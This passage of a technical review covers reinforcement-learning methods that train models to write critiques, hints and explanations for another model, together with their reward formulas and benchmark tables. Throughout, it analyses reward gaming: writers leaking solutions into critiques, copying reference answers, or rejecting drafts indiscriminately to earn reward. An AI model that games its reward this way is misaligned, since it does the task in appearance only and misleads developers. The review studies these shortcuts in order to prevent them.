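This made the verdicts more accurate, but the answerer still solved only 8.36% of the problems after revising.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the answerer writes four drafts per problem and the writer produces eight critiques of each draft. The answerer revises the draft once per critique, and the critique receives a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all tests and 0 otherwise. GRPO compares critiques of the same draft, so rewarding final correctness has the same effect as rewarding the change in correctness from the draft.

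The reward is very noisy because it depends on both the critique and which revision the answerer happens to produce. Suppose half of the critiques lead to a right revision 10% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. The reward then has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Only 0.01 of that comes from differences between critiques, and the other 0.15 comes from randomness in the answerer's revisions. Xie and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization, but its reward predictions were unstable, so they switched to GRPO. GRPO removes the differences between easy and hard problems, but not the randomness of a single revision. Averaging eight revisions per critique would reduce the 0.15 to about 0.02, but would require generating eight times as many revisions.

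Some answerers add to the noise by repeating their previous answer after a critique. *Seq@K* (2026) reports that 48% of the revised programs from Qwen3 Coder Flash were identical to the previous attempt, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. With an answerer like Qwen3 Coder Flash, even an excellent critique of a wrong draft would often receive no reward.

The table shows the results on CodeContests with Qwen2.5-Coder as the answerer. All figures are percentages of all problems.

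| Source of critiques | Solved | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | | |
| Untrained model | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Writer after supervised stage | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| GPT-4o | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| Writer after both stages | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| Writer after both stages, five rounds | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

Only 7.88% of the drafts were correct to begin with, so the last column understates how often critiques spoiled correct drafts. The supervised writer's critiques spoiled 38% of them, and the fully trained writer's spoiled 11%. Reinforcement learning added 3.4 points in total, about 2.2 of them from spoiling fewer correct drafts. The trained writer did not fix more drafts than GPT-4o, and its lead comes from spoiling fewer. It isn't clear how much of this is due to better advice and how much to the verdict, since a verdict of "correct"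 ends the revising.

Gains were smaller on two easier benchmarks, with scores rising from 30.5 to 33.2 on LiveCodeBench and from 77.8 to 78.8 on MBPP+. On LiveCodeBench, the share of programs that ran out of time rose from 10.5% to 16.6%. Xie and colleagues attribute this to more comprehensive solutions, but one of their sample critiques suggests that the revised programs may use slower algorithms. The draft program counts certain substrings in a single pass but mishandles overlaps. The critique's suggested fix is to check every possible substring with nested loops, which is easier to get right but much slower.

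### Helping a stronger answerer

Xie and colleagues also used the trained writer with GPT-4o, which solves far more CodeContests problems than the answerer used in training.

| Critiques of GPT-4o's drafts | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.61 | 32.32 | 77.67 |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 20.24 | 35.36 | 76.67 |
| GPT-4o itself | 20.97 | 34.82 | 77.41 |
| Trained writer | 23.03 | 33.39 | 77.83 |

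On CodeContests, the trained critic clearly helps, and GPT-4o reaches 25.45% after five rounds. On LiveCodeBench, the same model without the training helps almost three times as much as the trained critic. Averaged over the three benchmarks, GPT-4o scores 44.75 with the trained critic's critiques and 44.40 with its own. A weaker critic can therefore help a stronger answerer, but the evidence that CTRL's training makes the critic more helpful comes almost entirely from CodeContests.

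### Rewarding the verdict as well as the revision

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that rewarding a critic only for the success of revisions is not enough to train it well. The researchers first fine-tuned an answerer to follow critiques, then fixed its weights and trained critics on grade-school mathematics with three different rewards. Rewarding the revision's final score, or the change in score from draft to revision, made the critic too cautious. It spoiled fewer right answers but became little better at fixing wrong ones. The third reward gave 1 for a repair, 0.2 for a preserved right answer and 0 for a wrong revision. With it, the critic fixed more drafts but failed to reduce the number it spoiled. Under each reward, the critic got better at recognizing either right drafts or wrong ones, and worse at recognizing the others.

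The two-stage method first trains the critic to judge whether the draft is correct, with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. In the second stage, the reward is the final score plus 0.2 for a correct verdict. With 3-billion-parameter models, accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 36.9% without critiques, 46.1% with the researchers' own version of CTRL and 48.6% with the two-stage method. The share of correct verdicts was 69.3% for CTRL and 82.8% for the two-stage method.

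When Xi and colleagues replaced the final score in the second stage with the change from the draft's score, accuracy fell to 48.2 on MATH and from 56.7 to 53.9 on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems. They suggest that the final score works better because it matches the test metric, but chance is a more likely explanation because subtracting the draft's score doesn't change the expected gradient.

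*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) started from the problem that a critique writer can judge drafts well but give advice that barely helps the answerer improve them. After supervised training, its 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 writer judged 80.6% of drafts correctly on AIME 2025, up from 51.8%. Yet revising with its critiques raised the answerer's accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The critiques often located an error without explaining how to correct it.

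Their reinforcement learning reward is

R = R_j + λ · R_r,

where R_j is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. R_r is the share of eight revisions that are right, but it counts only if the draft is wrong and the writer called it wrong. With λ = 1, a critique that correctly rejects a draft earns 1 if no revision succeeds and 1.75 if six do. Missing the error earns 0. For a right draft, approval earns 1 and rejection earns 0.

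R_j is meant to prevent indiscriminate criticism. Without it, the writer could reject every draft without losing reward, because R_r is zero for every correct draft whatever the critique says. In use, the answerer revises only rejected drafts, so each false alarm risks changing a correct answer to a wrong one. Without R_r, an empty critique such as "there is an error" would receive the same reward as advice that leads to the solution.

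The combination still slightly favors rejection. If a draft is wrong with probability p and a share s of revisions would succeed, the average reward is p(1 + λs) for rejecting it and 1 − p for approving it. Rejection has the higher average reward when p is above 1/(2 + λs), which is 40% for λ = 1 and s = 0.5. GRPO's rescaling changes the exact threshold.

Eight critiques with eight revisions each make 64 revisions per draft. To save compute, Tang, Xiang and colleagues trained with the verdict reward alone for 600 steps and added R_r only for the last 300. The table gives accuracy after one revision, with Qwen2.5-14B as the answerer.

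| Training of the writer | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critiques | 14.4 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| Supervised only | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Verdict reward | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| Verdict reward, continued | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

The verdict reward alone adds between 4.6 and 7.0 points to the supervised result, and the revision reward adds another 1.3 to 2.1. With a stronger base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the three scores went from 55.1 to 56.3, from 73.5 to 72.8 and from 80.4 to 80.3 in the last stage. Rewarding successful revisions therefore added little or nothing for that model, even though the last stage also included 300 more training steps.

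RefCritic's tests with larger models used the critique writer's verdicts to remove suspect answers before a majority vote. This raised the accuracy of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, by 1.5 points with 32 answers per problem, which shows that the verdicts also help a stronger model. The larger models did not revise their answers, so the tests don't show whether the writer's advice would help them too.

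### A 2026 successor with a partly fixed answerer

Several newer methods train the answerer too. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), for example, updates the critic alongside the agent. *ProCrit* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the original design. It first trains the critic with the answerer fixed, then trains the answerer with the critic fixed.

The task is to decide whether a post with text and an image is sarcastic. A critique gets a reward of +1 if the revision corrects a wrong draft, −1 if it makes a correct draft wrong, and 0 otherwise. The model that writes the critique also grades the draft from 0 to 2, and a second reward favors high grades for correct drafts and low grades for wrong ones.

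On the main benchmark, the finished answerer had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 81.1 without revision. The score dropped to 75.9 when the answerer revised without a critique. With critiques from the writer, it was 81.5 after supervised training and 83.1 after reinforcement learning. Removing the reward for change lowered the score to 82.6, and removing the reward for grades lowered it to 82.2, so neither matters much by itself. On RedEval, a set of posts from a different website, revision lowered the score from 84.8 to 83.7.

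Sarcasm detection has only two possible answers, so telling the answerer that its draft is wrong reveals the right one. The writer can classify the post and have the answerer adopt that label. The improvement from 81.1 to 83.1 could therefore have come from the writer learning either to criticize reasoning or to detect sarcasm.

### Solutions hidden in critiques

In mathematics and programming, a critique can contain a complete solution, unlike a verdict, which doesn't reveal the answer. If the writer includes a correct solution, the answerer only has to copy it. As with RAPID's captions, this increases the writer's reward when its solutions lead to more correct answers than ordinary criticism does, and reinforcement learning may gradually improve those solutions.

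*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) provides indirect evidence of how strong this incentive is. The study compared kinds of automatic feedback in 50 text-based games, without training a critic. Feedback that gave the location of an error, the rejected value and the permitted alternatives raised a 14-billion-parameter model's success rate by 44 percentage points over raw error messages. When the feedback left out the alternatives, the success rate was close to that with raw messages. If trained critics face similar conditions, they will earn more reward for supplying the correction than for explaining the mistake.

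CTRL tries to keep critiques from giving away solutions by including the instruction "Do NOT provide direct solutions" in the writer's prompt. It doesn't penalize critiques that break this rule, and the training limit of 768 tokens per critique leaves room for a short program. RefCritic's prompt also forbids exposing answers, and Tang, Xiang and colleagues used rules to filter the supervised data for examples that might leak a solution. The reward in the next stage doesn't penalize leaks, so the writer could learn to leak solutions again.

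Neither paper reports how often critiques contained a solution. Xie and colleagues measured how similar the revised programs were to the drafts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.48 with the untrained model's critiques and 0.31 with the trained writer's. They take this as a sign that the trained writer is more likely to recommend major changes, but copying solutions from the critiques would also lower the similarity.

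The sample critiques contain no code, though one comes close to a solution. The problem states whether each neighboring pair in a circle of unknown numbers is equal, and the task is to decide whether such a circle can exist. The critique names a suitable data structure, explains how to process the equal and unequal pairs, and describes the final check for contradictions, so the answerer only has to translate this into Python.

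The results with GPT-4o are some evidence against wholesale copying. Before training, the writer's model solved 7.88% of CodeContests problems and GPT-4o solved 20.61%, so replacing GPT-4o's programs with the writer's would probably have reduced the number of problems solved. But the writer may have become a better programmer through training, and Xie and colleagues don't report how many problems the trained writer can solve itself.

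Critiques that reveal a short answer are easy to filter. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses critiques to help train a student model. One variant of its method deletes any criticism that contains the reference answer, unless the student's solution already contains it, so a critique can still quote that solution. For programs, the sandbox could run any code found in a critique and flag code that passes the tests. Neither check would catch an algorithm described in words.

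## Explanations written with the answer in view

A critic can leak a solution only after working it out. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) instead give the writer the full solution at the start and ask it only to explain how to reach it. They call such writers Reinforcement-Learned Teachers (RLTs).

The explanations are meant as training data. Developers often train a small model to imitate a larger model's written reasoning, which is called distillation. The larger model has usually learned from rewards for solving problems itself. Cetin and colleagues argue that this is the wrong way to train a teacher model, and that a small model may be able to explain a solution it could not have found on its own.

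The fixed model in this pipeline fills the answerer's role but doesn't generate an answer. A program gives it the question, the explanation and the known solution, and records the probability the model assigns to each solution token given the preceding text. ReQueR's leak check uses nearly the same measurement, but to penalize texts instead of rewarding them. Below, "answerer" still means the fixed model, and "student" means a model later trained on the finished explanations.

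### The reward, term by term

Let q be the question, t the explanation and s the solution, which is usually a written-out solution or a program with comments, not just a final number. The first term scores the solution tokens:

r_S = mean of log P(sₖ | q, t, earlier solution tokens) + α · (the lowest of these log probabilities),

where P is the answerer's probability. A log probability is 0 for a certain token and falls further below 0 as the token becomes less likely.

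The score includes the minimum because an average can hide a low probability at the decisive step. Suppose the answerer gives 19 of a solution's 20 tokens a probability of 0.99 and the decisive one 0.4. The average log probability is −0.055, equivalent to about 0.95 per token, although the answerer might well have written something else at the decisive step. With α = 0.01, however, the minimum lowers the score by only another 0.009.

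The second term scores the explanation. At each of its tokens, the program compares two sets of next-token probabilities. The writer's probabilities depend on the question, the solution and the explanation so far, and the answerer's on the question and the explanation so far. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence is

D = Σᵥ P_writer(v) · log [P_writer(v) / P_answerer(v)],

summed over all possible next tokens v. It is zero when the two models agree, and large when the writer is confident of a token that the answerer considers unlikely. The term is r_D = mean D + α · max D, and the full reward is

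R = r_S − λ · r_D, with λ = 3.

An explanation that breaks the required format or exceeds the maximum length gets a further penalty of 1.

There is a theoretical reason to subtract a divergence. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAVR*, start from the probability that a model reaches the answer y* on its own, which is the sum over all reasoning texts z of π(z | q) · π(y* | q, z). If w is any other distribution over texts, such as that of a writer who sees the answer, then Jensen's inequality gives

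log π(y* | q) ≥ (average of log π(y* | q, z) for texts z drawn from w) − D(w ‖ π).

An explanation that makes the answer obvious does little to raise the bound if the model would almost never have written that explanation without seeing the answer. The RLT reward has the same two parts, but it averages over tokens and weights the divergence by 3, so the bound doesn't apply to it directly.

### What stating the answer earns

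For example, the multiples of 3 between 100 and 200 add up to 4950. Suppose, for simplicity, that the solution is just this number and that the models process it as one token. With made-up probabilities and divergences, an ordinary explanation token might have a divergence of 0.05. If the writer puts "4950" at the start, it gives that token a probability close to 1 while the answerer gives it 0.02, so the divergence there is about log 50, or 3.9.

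| Explanation | Length in tokens | Answerer's probability of 4950 | r_S | 3 · r_D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Add them up carefully" | 10 | 0.30 | −1.22 | 0.15 | −1.37 |
| 33 terms with an average of 150, so 4950 | 40 | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.15 | −0.26 |
| States 4950 at once | 10 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 1.43 | −1.48 |
| States 4950 at once, then continues | 1,000 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.28 | −0.33 |

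The first term alone would rank the bare answer above the derivation. Adding the divergence term moves the bare answer to last. The derivation also contains the number, but the answerer already assigns it a high probability by the time it appears.

The last row shows the weakness. One improbable token among a thousand barely changes the average, and α reduces the maximum to a hundredth of its size. Stating the answer early lowers this explanation's score by about 0.13, much less than the explanation gains over the vague one in the first row.

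When the solution is written out, the writer gains too little from announcing the final number to make it worthwhile. In a 200-token solution, raising the probability of a single token from 0.30 to 0.95 adds less than 0.02 to r_S. Copying the whole solution into the explanation gains far more, because it makes every solution token easy to predict. But copying also raises the divergence at many tokens, which noticeably increases the average. The penalty should therefore work well against wholesale copying and only weakly against a single early sentence.

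### A graded score instead of right or wrong

Unlike a reward of 0 or 1, the RLT reward almost always differs between two explanations, so every problem provides a signal from the first step, including problems that neither model can solve. *OPOD* (2026) uses the same property to train a model that answers the problems itself. Part of that model's reward is how far its reasoning moves a second model toward the correct answer, even when its own final answer is wrong.

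The score also has no sampling noise from the answerer. In CTRL, a critique's reward of 1 or 0 depends on a single randomly sampled revision, while the same RLT explanation always gets the same score from the same models. Scoring takes little compute because the answerer reads the text without generating any. Cetin and colleagues report that writing the explanations took more than 90% of training time.

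In exchange, the pipeline loses the check that made the reward verifiable. In HiLL, the hint writer also sees a solution, but the solver has to produce an answer that a program can mark. The RLT answerer only has to assign high probabilities to the reference solution's tokens as the program feeds them in, and it may still go wrong when writing a solution by itself. An explanation that prepares the answerer for the reference solution's wording also has a scoring advantage over one that leads to an equally good solution in other words. GRPO can also amplify meaningless differences between explanations.

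### Students trained on the explanations

The writer and the answerer both start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cetin and colleagues trained the writer for 125 steps on problems from a collection of just under 17,000 in mathematics and coding. Each step used 1,024 explanations, 64 per problem, so training covered only about 2,000 of the problems. They then used the finished writer to generate explanations for the whole collection, and trained new students on those explanations.

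The main baseline, from the company Bespoke Labs, uses the same problems. DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, wrote the reasoning for it, and another model cleaned that reasoning up. The table gives average accuracy over AIME 2024, MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

| Source of the reasoning | 7B student, 1,000 examples | 7B student, 17,000 | 32B student, 1,000 | 32B student, 17,000 |
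|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.2 | 39.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, cleaned up | 42.4 | 46.6 | 65.6 | 71.5 |
| 7B RLT | 47.4 | 49.5 | 71.4 | 73.2 |

The RLT does better in every comparison, even when the student is more than four times the RLT's size. Sakana AI, where Cetin and colleagues work, says training the 32B student takes less than a day on a single compute node.

Some of the margins are small. The 7B students scored 23.3 and 20.0 on AIME with one attempt per problem, a difference of one correct answer out of 30 (seven against six), and that problem accounts for more than a third of the 2.9-point lead. The 7B student trained on R1's reasoning did slightly better on LiveCodeBench (36.1 against 34.6). The advantage is more convincing with 1,000 examples, at 5 to 6 points for both sizes of student.

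The small teacher's reliance on the large one also complicates the comparison. Before reinforcement learning, the writer was trained briefly on the Bespoke collection, which consists of R1's reasoning. The answerer was also trained on that collection, so the divergence term pulls explanations toward a model trained to imitate R1. The result is better described as a low-compute way to improve on R1's reasoning than as a way to do without it.

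The writer's explanations were useful for training students even before reinforcement learning. Cetin and colleagues had it write 16 explanations per problem, ranked them by the RLT reward and trained one student on each rank. Students trained on higher-ranked explanations performed better, with a correlation above 0.89. The top-ranked explanations produced 90% of the gain from R1's reasoning, which would be about 6.7 points. After reinforcement learning, the writer's full collection of explanations produced a gain of 10.3 points, so perhaps two-thirds of that gain could be had from the warm start and picking the best of 16.

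The ablation shows how much depends on the divergence term:

| Reward used to train the writer | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No student training | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 | 39.2 |
| Full reward | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 | 49.5 |
| Without the minimum and maximum | 23.3 | 79.0 | 40.0 | 47.4 |
| Without the divergence term | 6.7 | 63.8 | 31.8 | 34.1 |

Without the divergence term, the writer learned to repeat the solution. In one example, which asks how many sheets of paper are needed to print an N-page document on both sides, the "reasoning" is a copy of the solution, including its headings and code. Students trained on such texts did worse than with no training. Removing the minimum and maximum did less harm, but explanations grew to nearly twice the length of R1's, with many repetitive steps.

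To test transfer, Cetin and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The RLT, which had never trained on Countdown, explained 16,000 puzzles with known solutions. A student trained on these explanations beat the 50.8 scored by a model trained directly on Countdown with reinforcement learning. The result is impressive, but it comes from one puzzle for which a program can generate unlimited solutions, whereas in most new domains somebody has to supply them first.

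Later methods keep the divergence but change other parts of the training setup. In *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) train a model to rewrite R1's reasoning to be predictable to a particular student, and set the reward to zero if the rewrite still contains abandoned attempts or mentions that it is a rewrite. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) train teacher and student together as one model, so their pipeline has no fixed answerer. In their early experiments, training the teacher before the student, as with RLTs, worked less well.

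### The cost of reasoning toward a known answer

The RLT approach assumes that reasoning written with the answer in view can be good training material. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, July 2026) gives reason to doubt this. The researchers had Qwen3-8B write reasoning for 935 mathematics problems, once with each of two prompts. One prompt contained only the problem, and the other also contained the answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only reasoning with a correct final answer and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on the reasoning from each prompt.

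| Test | Trained on answer-blind reasoning | Trained on answer-visible reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 |
| MBPP+ (programming, separate training data) | 68.3 | 58.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (multiple choice) | 37.6 | 40.2 |

The untrained model scores 95.2 on MATH-500, so answer-blind training left its score unchanged. Answer-visible training lowered it by 16 points, even though every training example ended in the right answer. The drop is larger on harder problems, and on multiple-choice questions the small difference is within noise. The answer-visible texts were shorter, but length doesn't explain the drop, because a student trained on answer-blind texts that Lee and colleagues had cut to the same length still scored 95.0.

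The harm seems to come mainly from the single line that first states the answer. Of the texts written with the answer visible, 47% gave it within the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 27% of those written without seeing it. A student model trained only on these early-answer texts scored 64.2, and one trained on the rest scored 86.2. When Lee and colleagues deleted the first line giving the answer from each early-answer text, typically 1.4% of the text, the score rose to 88.8.

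The harm comes mostly from the request to reason toward the answer, and seeing the answer is not very harmful in itself. The student scored 90.7 when the prompt still included the answer but gave an instruction to derive it first and state it only at the end. Two more neutral prompts gave 93.7 and 94.3. The harm ranged from 1 to 30 points across the eight models that Lee and colleagues tested.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, report an even larger drop. After training on reasoning written with the answer visible, Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025 fell from 70.0 to 33.3. An instruction to hide the answer until the end, much like the one that helped in Lee and colleagues' experiment, raised the score only to 35.0. However, the training data came from general chat queries with little competition mathematics,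 and the AIME comparison doesn't include a student trained on reasoning written for the same queries without the answer, so the drop may be due as much to the data as to the visible answer.

Peng and colleagues' measures of leakage are more relevant here. One is the share of the answer's improbability that the reasoning removes. They treat a very high value as a sign that the text leaks the answer, yet the first term of the RLT reward essentially maximizes this share. They accept that valid reasoning also makes the answer more predictable, so this measure alone can't distinguish a derivation from a leak. A second measure, how much more certain the writer is of each token when it is given the answer, resembles the RLT divergence term.

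### Whether the divergence term would prevent the damage

Lee and colleagues did not test RLTs, and Cetin and colleagues did not have the same writer explain the same problems with and without the solution. Whether a reward like the one Cetin and colleagues used avoids the damage is therefore untested.

The divergence term should help. Lee and colleagues attribute the damage to the student learning to imitate text that depends on an answer it won't have later, and the term penalizes this mismatch. In the ablation, students improved with the term and got worse without it. But a writer trained by reinforcement learning to copy solutions is a much worse teacher than a model that merely sees the answer in its prompt, so the ablation doesn't show that the term also removes the subtler problem.

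*RAVR*, which uses one model in both roles and updates its weights, offers some support. It trains the model on reasoning written with the answer in view, using a reward with both terms, and also trains it on attempts made without the answer. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 40.9 on GPQA Diamond, compared with 35.0 for GRPO and 35.4 for DAPO. However, GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test, and Lee and colleagues found no damage on tests of that kind.

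The strongest reason to doubt that the penalty works is that most of the harm may come from a single sentence. If that sentence is only 1.4% of the text, a penalty averaged over all tokens is poorly suited to removing it. The reward's maximum term should respond to one improbable sentence, but with α = 0.01 it has very little weight. For written-out solutions, an early answer should still lower the reward slightly, but in GRPO, larger differences between explanations could easily obscure a difference of about 0.1.

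The RLT students' gains also do not rule out hidden damage. The students started from a model that scored 74.2 on MATH-500, which left plenty of room to improve. Lee and colleagues tested one model in a similar position, a 7-billion-parameter distillation of R1 that scored 79.6. Answer-visible training raised its score to 82.4, which would look like a success on its own, but answer-blind training raised it to 89.7.

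The closest comparison to RLTs without the answer in view is a 7B model trained to solve problems by ordinary reinforcement learning. Cetin and colleagues used its reasoning to prepare a student for a further round of reinforcement learning, and the student scored 38.6, compared with 50.5 after RLT explanations. The gap is large, but the comparison model apparently had no warm start on R1's reasoning, so having the solution in the prompt is only one of several differences between it and the RLT.

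Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested a related method in which a frozen copy of a model graded a student's own reasoning token by token, with or without seeing a worked solution. Seeing the solution raised the copy's accuracy on hard problems from at most 3% to between 41% and 64%, though a third of the confirmed improvements closely reproduced the text it had been shown. It did not make the copy a better teacher. When the copy could reason at length and the student could not, students taught without the solution scored 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points higher at the three model sizes than those taught with it, though the 1.4-point difference was within noise.

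RLTs could be tested directly with few resources because Cetin and colleagues have released their models. Anyone could count how often the explanations state the answer in the first fifth of the text, delete those statements and retrain a student. A fuller test would compare RLT explanations with reasoning from a writer that had the same warm start but did not see the answer, using problems that this writer can solve both with and without it.

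## How answers leak and what other shortcuts training finds

A writer that has seen the solution to 12 × 7 can put "84" in its explanation without doing any arithmetic, while a hint writer that has seen only the question has to multiply before it can put "84" in its hint. The answerer can copy the number from either text, and the reward is the same. That reward reinforces copying the solution in the first case and solving the problem in the second, and the harm also differs.

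### Being given the answer and working it out

If the writer sees the reference answer, it can copy that answer into its text on every problem from the first step of training. When the answerer reliably repeats a stated answer, every text that states the reference answer earns the full reward. Once all the texts in a group do so, GRPO has no reward differences to learn from, and the texts stop improving even though the reward curve looks excellent.

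A writer without the reference answer can only leak an answer it has worked out. Let p be the chance that the writer's own answer is right, c the chance that the answerer copies a stated answer, and b the chance that the answerer succeeds when it ignores the text. A text that states an answer then earns on average

c · p + (1 − c) · b.

The writer can't change b. It can raise c by sounding more confident, which increases the reward only if p is above b, and it can raise p by getting better at the problems. The pipeline therefore becomes single-model training with a copying step at the end. This writer is sometimes wrong, unlike one that copies a supplied answer, so groups still contain both right and wrong answers and training continues.

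Stating the answer can get the writer more reward than giving a hint, depending on how the two models compare. Suppose the writer solves 60% of problems, and the answerer copies a stated answer 90% of the time and otherwise solves the problem alone. A weak answerer might solve 30% of problems alone and 50% with a good hint. Stating the answer then gives an average reward of 0.57, compared with 0.50 for the hint. A stronger answerer might solve 60% alone and 75% with the hint, so stating the answer gives only 0.60, compared with 0.75 for the hint. An answerer that reasons much better than the writer is therefore some protection against leaks, even without a penalty, though the protection weakens as the writer improves. This may partly explain why the 7-billion-parameter idea writer of Labiad and colleagues, paired with a 32-billion-parameter answerer, almost never stated an answer.

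Copying a supplied answer is harmful in almost any use, because the answer isn't supplied at test time. A student trained on explanations that copy the answer learns to state results it can't derive. In HiLL, which gives hints only during training, the solver would be rewarded for attempts it can't repeat without them.

A leaked answer that the writer worked out itself does little harm if the two models will always work together and only the final accuracy matters. But the second model then contributes little, so the developer should check whether the writer does as well alone. The leak is a problem if the text has another purpose, such as a hint for a pupil or a critique for a person to check. It can also reduce accuracy when developers switch to a better answerer. With the numbers above, a new answerer that solves 80% of the problems alone would drop to 62% if it copied the writer's answer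 nine times out of ten. That loss isn't inevitable, since ReQueR's rewrites still helped larger models when Zhou and colleagues removed the leak penalty.

Question-blind writers mostly escape both cases. An exception would be a photographed worksheet, where the image itself contains the question.

### What each test compares

Most leakage tests run the answerer several times and vary what it reads. An example text is "ten sevens are 70 and two sevens are 14, which makes 84".

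| What the answerer reads | What success suggests | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | The text was unnecessary | Whether the text leaks |
| Text alone | The text contains the answer | A complete method that lacks only the question's numbers |
| Question and text | The text helps, if accuracy is higher than with the question alone | Why it helps |
| Question and text, with the answer deleted | The rest of the text is sufficient | Partial results that leave one trivial step |
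| Question and text, read by a different answerer | The text doesn't depend on one model's quirks | Leaks, because any model can copy |

CapRL filters questions with a question-alone test, rejecting those that a model can answer without the image. RLAD's hint-only test is a text-alone test. ReQueR's perplexity penalty compares the original and rewritten questions using the probability of the answer instead of an actual attempt. RAPID's caption penalty makes no such comparison and only checks that the text contains a description. For critiques, the answerer's draft has to accompany the question in every row, and the text-alone test should reveal a solution copied into the critique.

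The text-alone test raises many false alarms. It flags the explanation of 12 × 7 above, although that explanation is a sound derivation that ends with its result. Lucky guesses cause more false alarms. If 20 out of 100 texts leak and the questions have four options, the answerer will also guess right on about 20 of the other 80, so about half of the flagged texts will not contain a leak. Repeating the test with shuffled options reduces this problem, and questions with open numerical answers largely avoid it.

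Deleting the answer errs in the other direction. Without "which makes 84", the text still gives 70 and 14, and the answerer only has to add them. Its accuracy will hardly change, so the text passes even though the writer solved nearly all of the problem. A drop in accuracy doesn't prove a leak either, because the deletion can leave a garbled sentence that confuses the answerer.

Testing with a different answerer is a poor way to detect leaks because a correct leaked answer works just as well for the new answerer. If the new answerer is better than the writer, leaks can show up indirectly when wrong leaked answers lower its accuracy.

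### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) combined three of these comparisons into one score for the explanations a model gives for its own outputs. *Simulatability* is how well an observer can predict those outputs. Their observer was T5-Base, a small language model. During training, they randomly left out the question or the explanation so that it could also predict from only one of them.

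For each item, the gain is

g = 1[right with question and explanation] − 1[right with question alone],

which is 1, 0 or −1. An item counts as leaking if the observer is also right with the explanation alone. The adjusted score is the plain average of two averages:

LAS = ½ · (mean gain on leaking items + mean gain on non-leaking items).

Suppose 90 out of 100 items leak. Averaged over repeated attempts, the explanations raise the observer's accuracy by 45 points on the leaking items and by 2 points on the other 10. The raw gain is 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 2 = 40.7 points. The adjusted gain is (45 + 2) / 2 = 23.5 points.

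Leaking items still make up half of the adjusted figure, so it differs from the gain without leakage, which would be 2 points in this example. Hase and colleagues include these items because they do not think that leaking makes an explanation bad. Excluding them would have discarded most of the explanations written by people, which by their test leaked about 85% of the time on a set of commonsense questions and about 97% of the time on a set about whether one sentence follows from another.

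Weighting the groups equally also makes the score noisy when one group is small. In the example, if the explanation turns failure into success on one non-leaking item, that group's average rises by 10 points and the adjusted score by 5. It is also hard to compare two writers, because each writer's texts determine which items count as leaking, so the groups contain different questions for each writer.

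The score measures how well an observer can predict a model's output, whether or not that output is correct. A two-model pipeline would replace the output with the reference answer, which causes trouble when the writer solves the problem itself. If the writer states a wrong answer, an observer who sees only the text won't predict the reference answer, so the item counts as non-leaking. Hase and colleagues give an example of how this could look. The question is when people buy more products, and the answer to predict is "economic boom". A human explanation repeats another option, "being able to use", and the observer picks that option. The item counts as non-leaking, with a gain of −1.

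Wrong stated answers would thus end up in the non-leaking group and lower its average, even though the writer behaved the same way as when its stated answers were right. A better test for these pipelines might be whether the answerer can reach the writer's stated answer, right or wrong, from the text alone.

Models that were given the output they had to explain got higher leakage-adjusted scores than models that weren't, and the best of them came close to human explanations. Hase and colleagues also trained the explaining model to help the observer predict the output, with a penalty for merely restating it. This method, an early relative of the two-model pipeline, improved the score in some settings.

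### Reasoning before and after the answer appears

A test can cut a text off before the answer appears instead of deleting the answer from it. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with reasoning that one model wrote and another read, without training either model. Three stronger models wrote the reasoning, and four weaker ones, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, read it in ten growing portions. The reader had to answer at once in one condition and could continue reasoning in the other.

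Given the complete reasoning, the readers almost matched the writers on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The average gap was 0.17 points, although the readers solved only 16% to 46% of those problems alone. When the readers had to answer at once, most of their success came from copying. In cases where the writer was right and the reader succeeded at some point, 94.5% of first successes came after the answer had appeared in the text. When the readers could continue reasoning, 88.1% of first successes came before the answer appeared.

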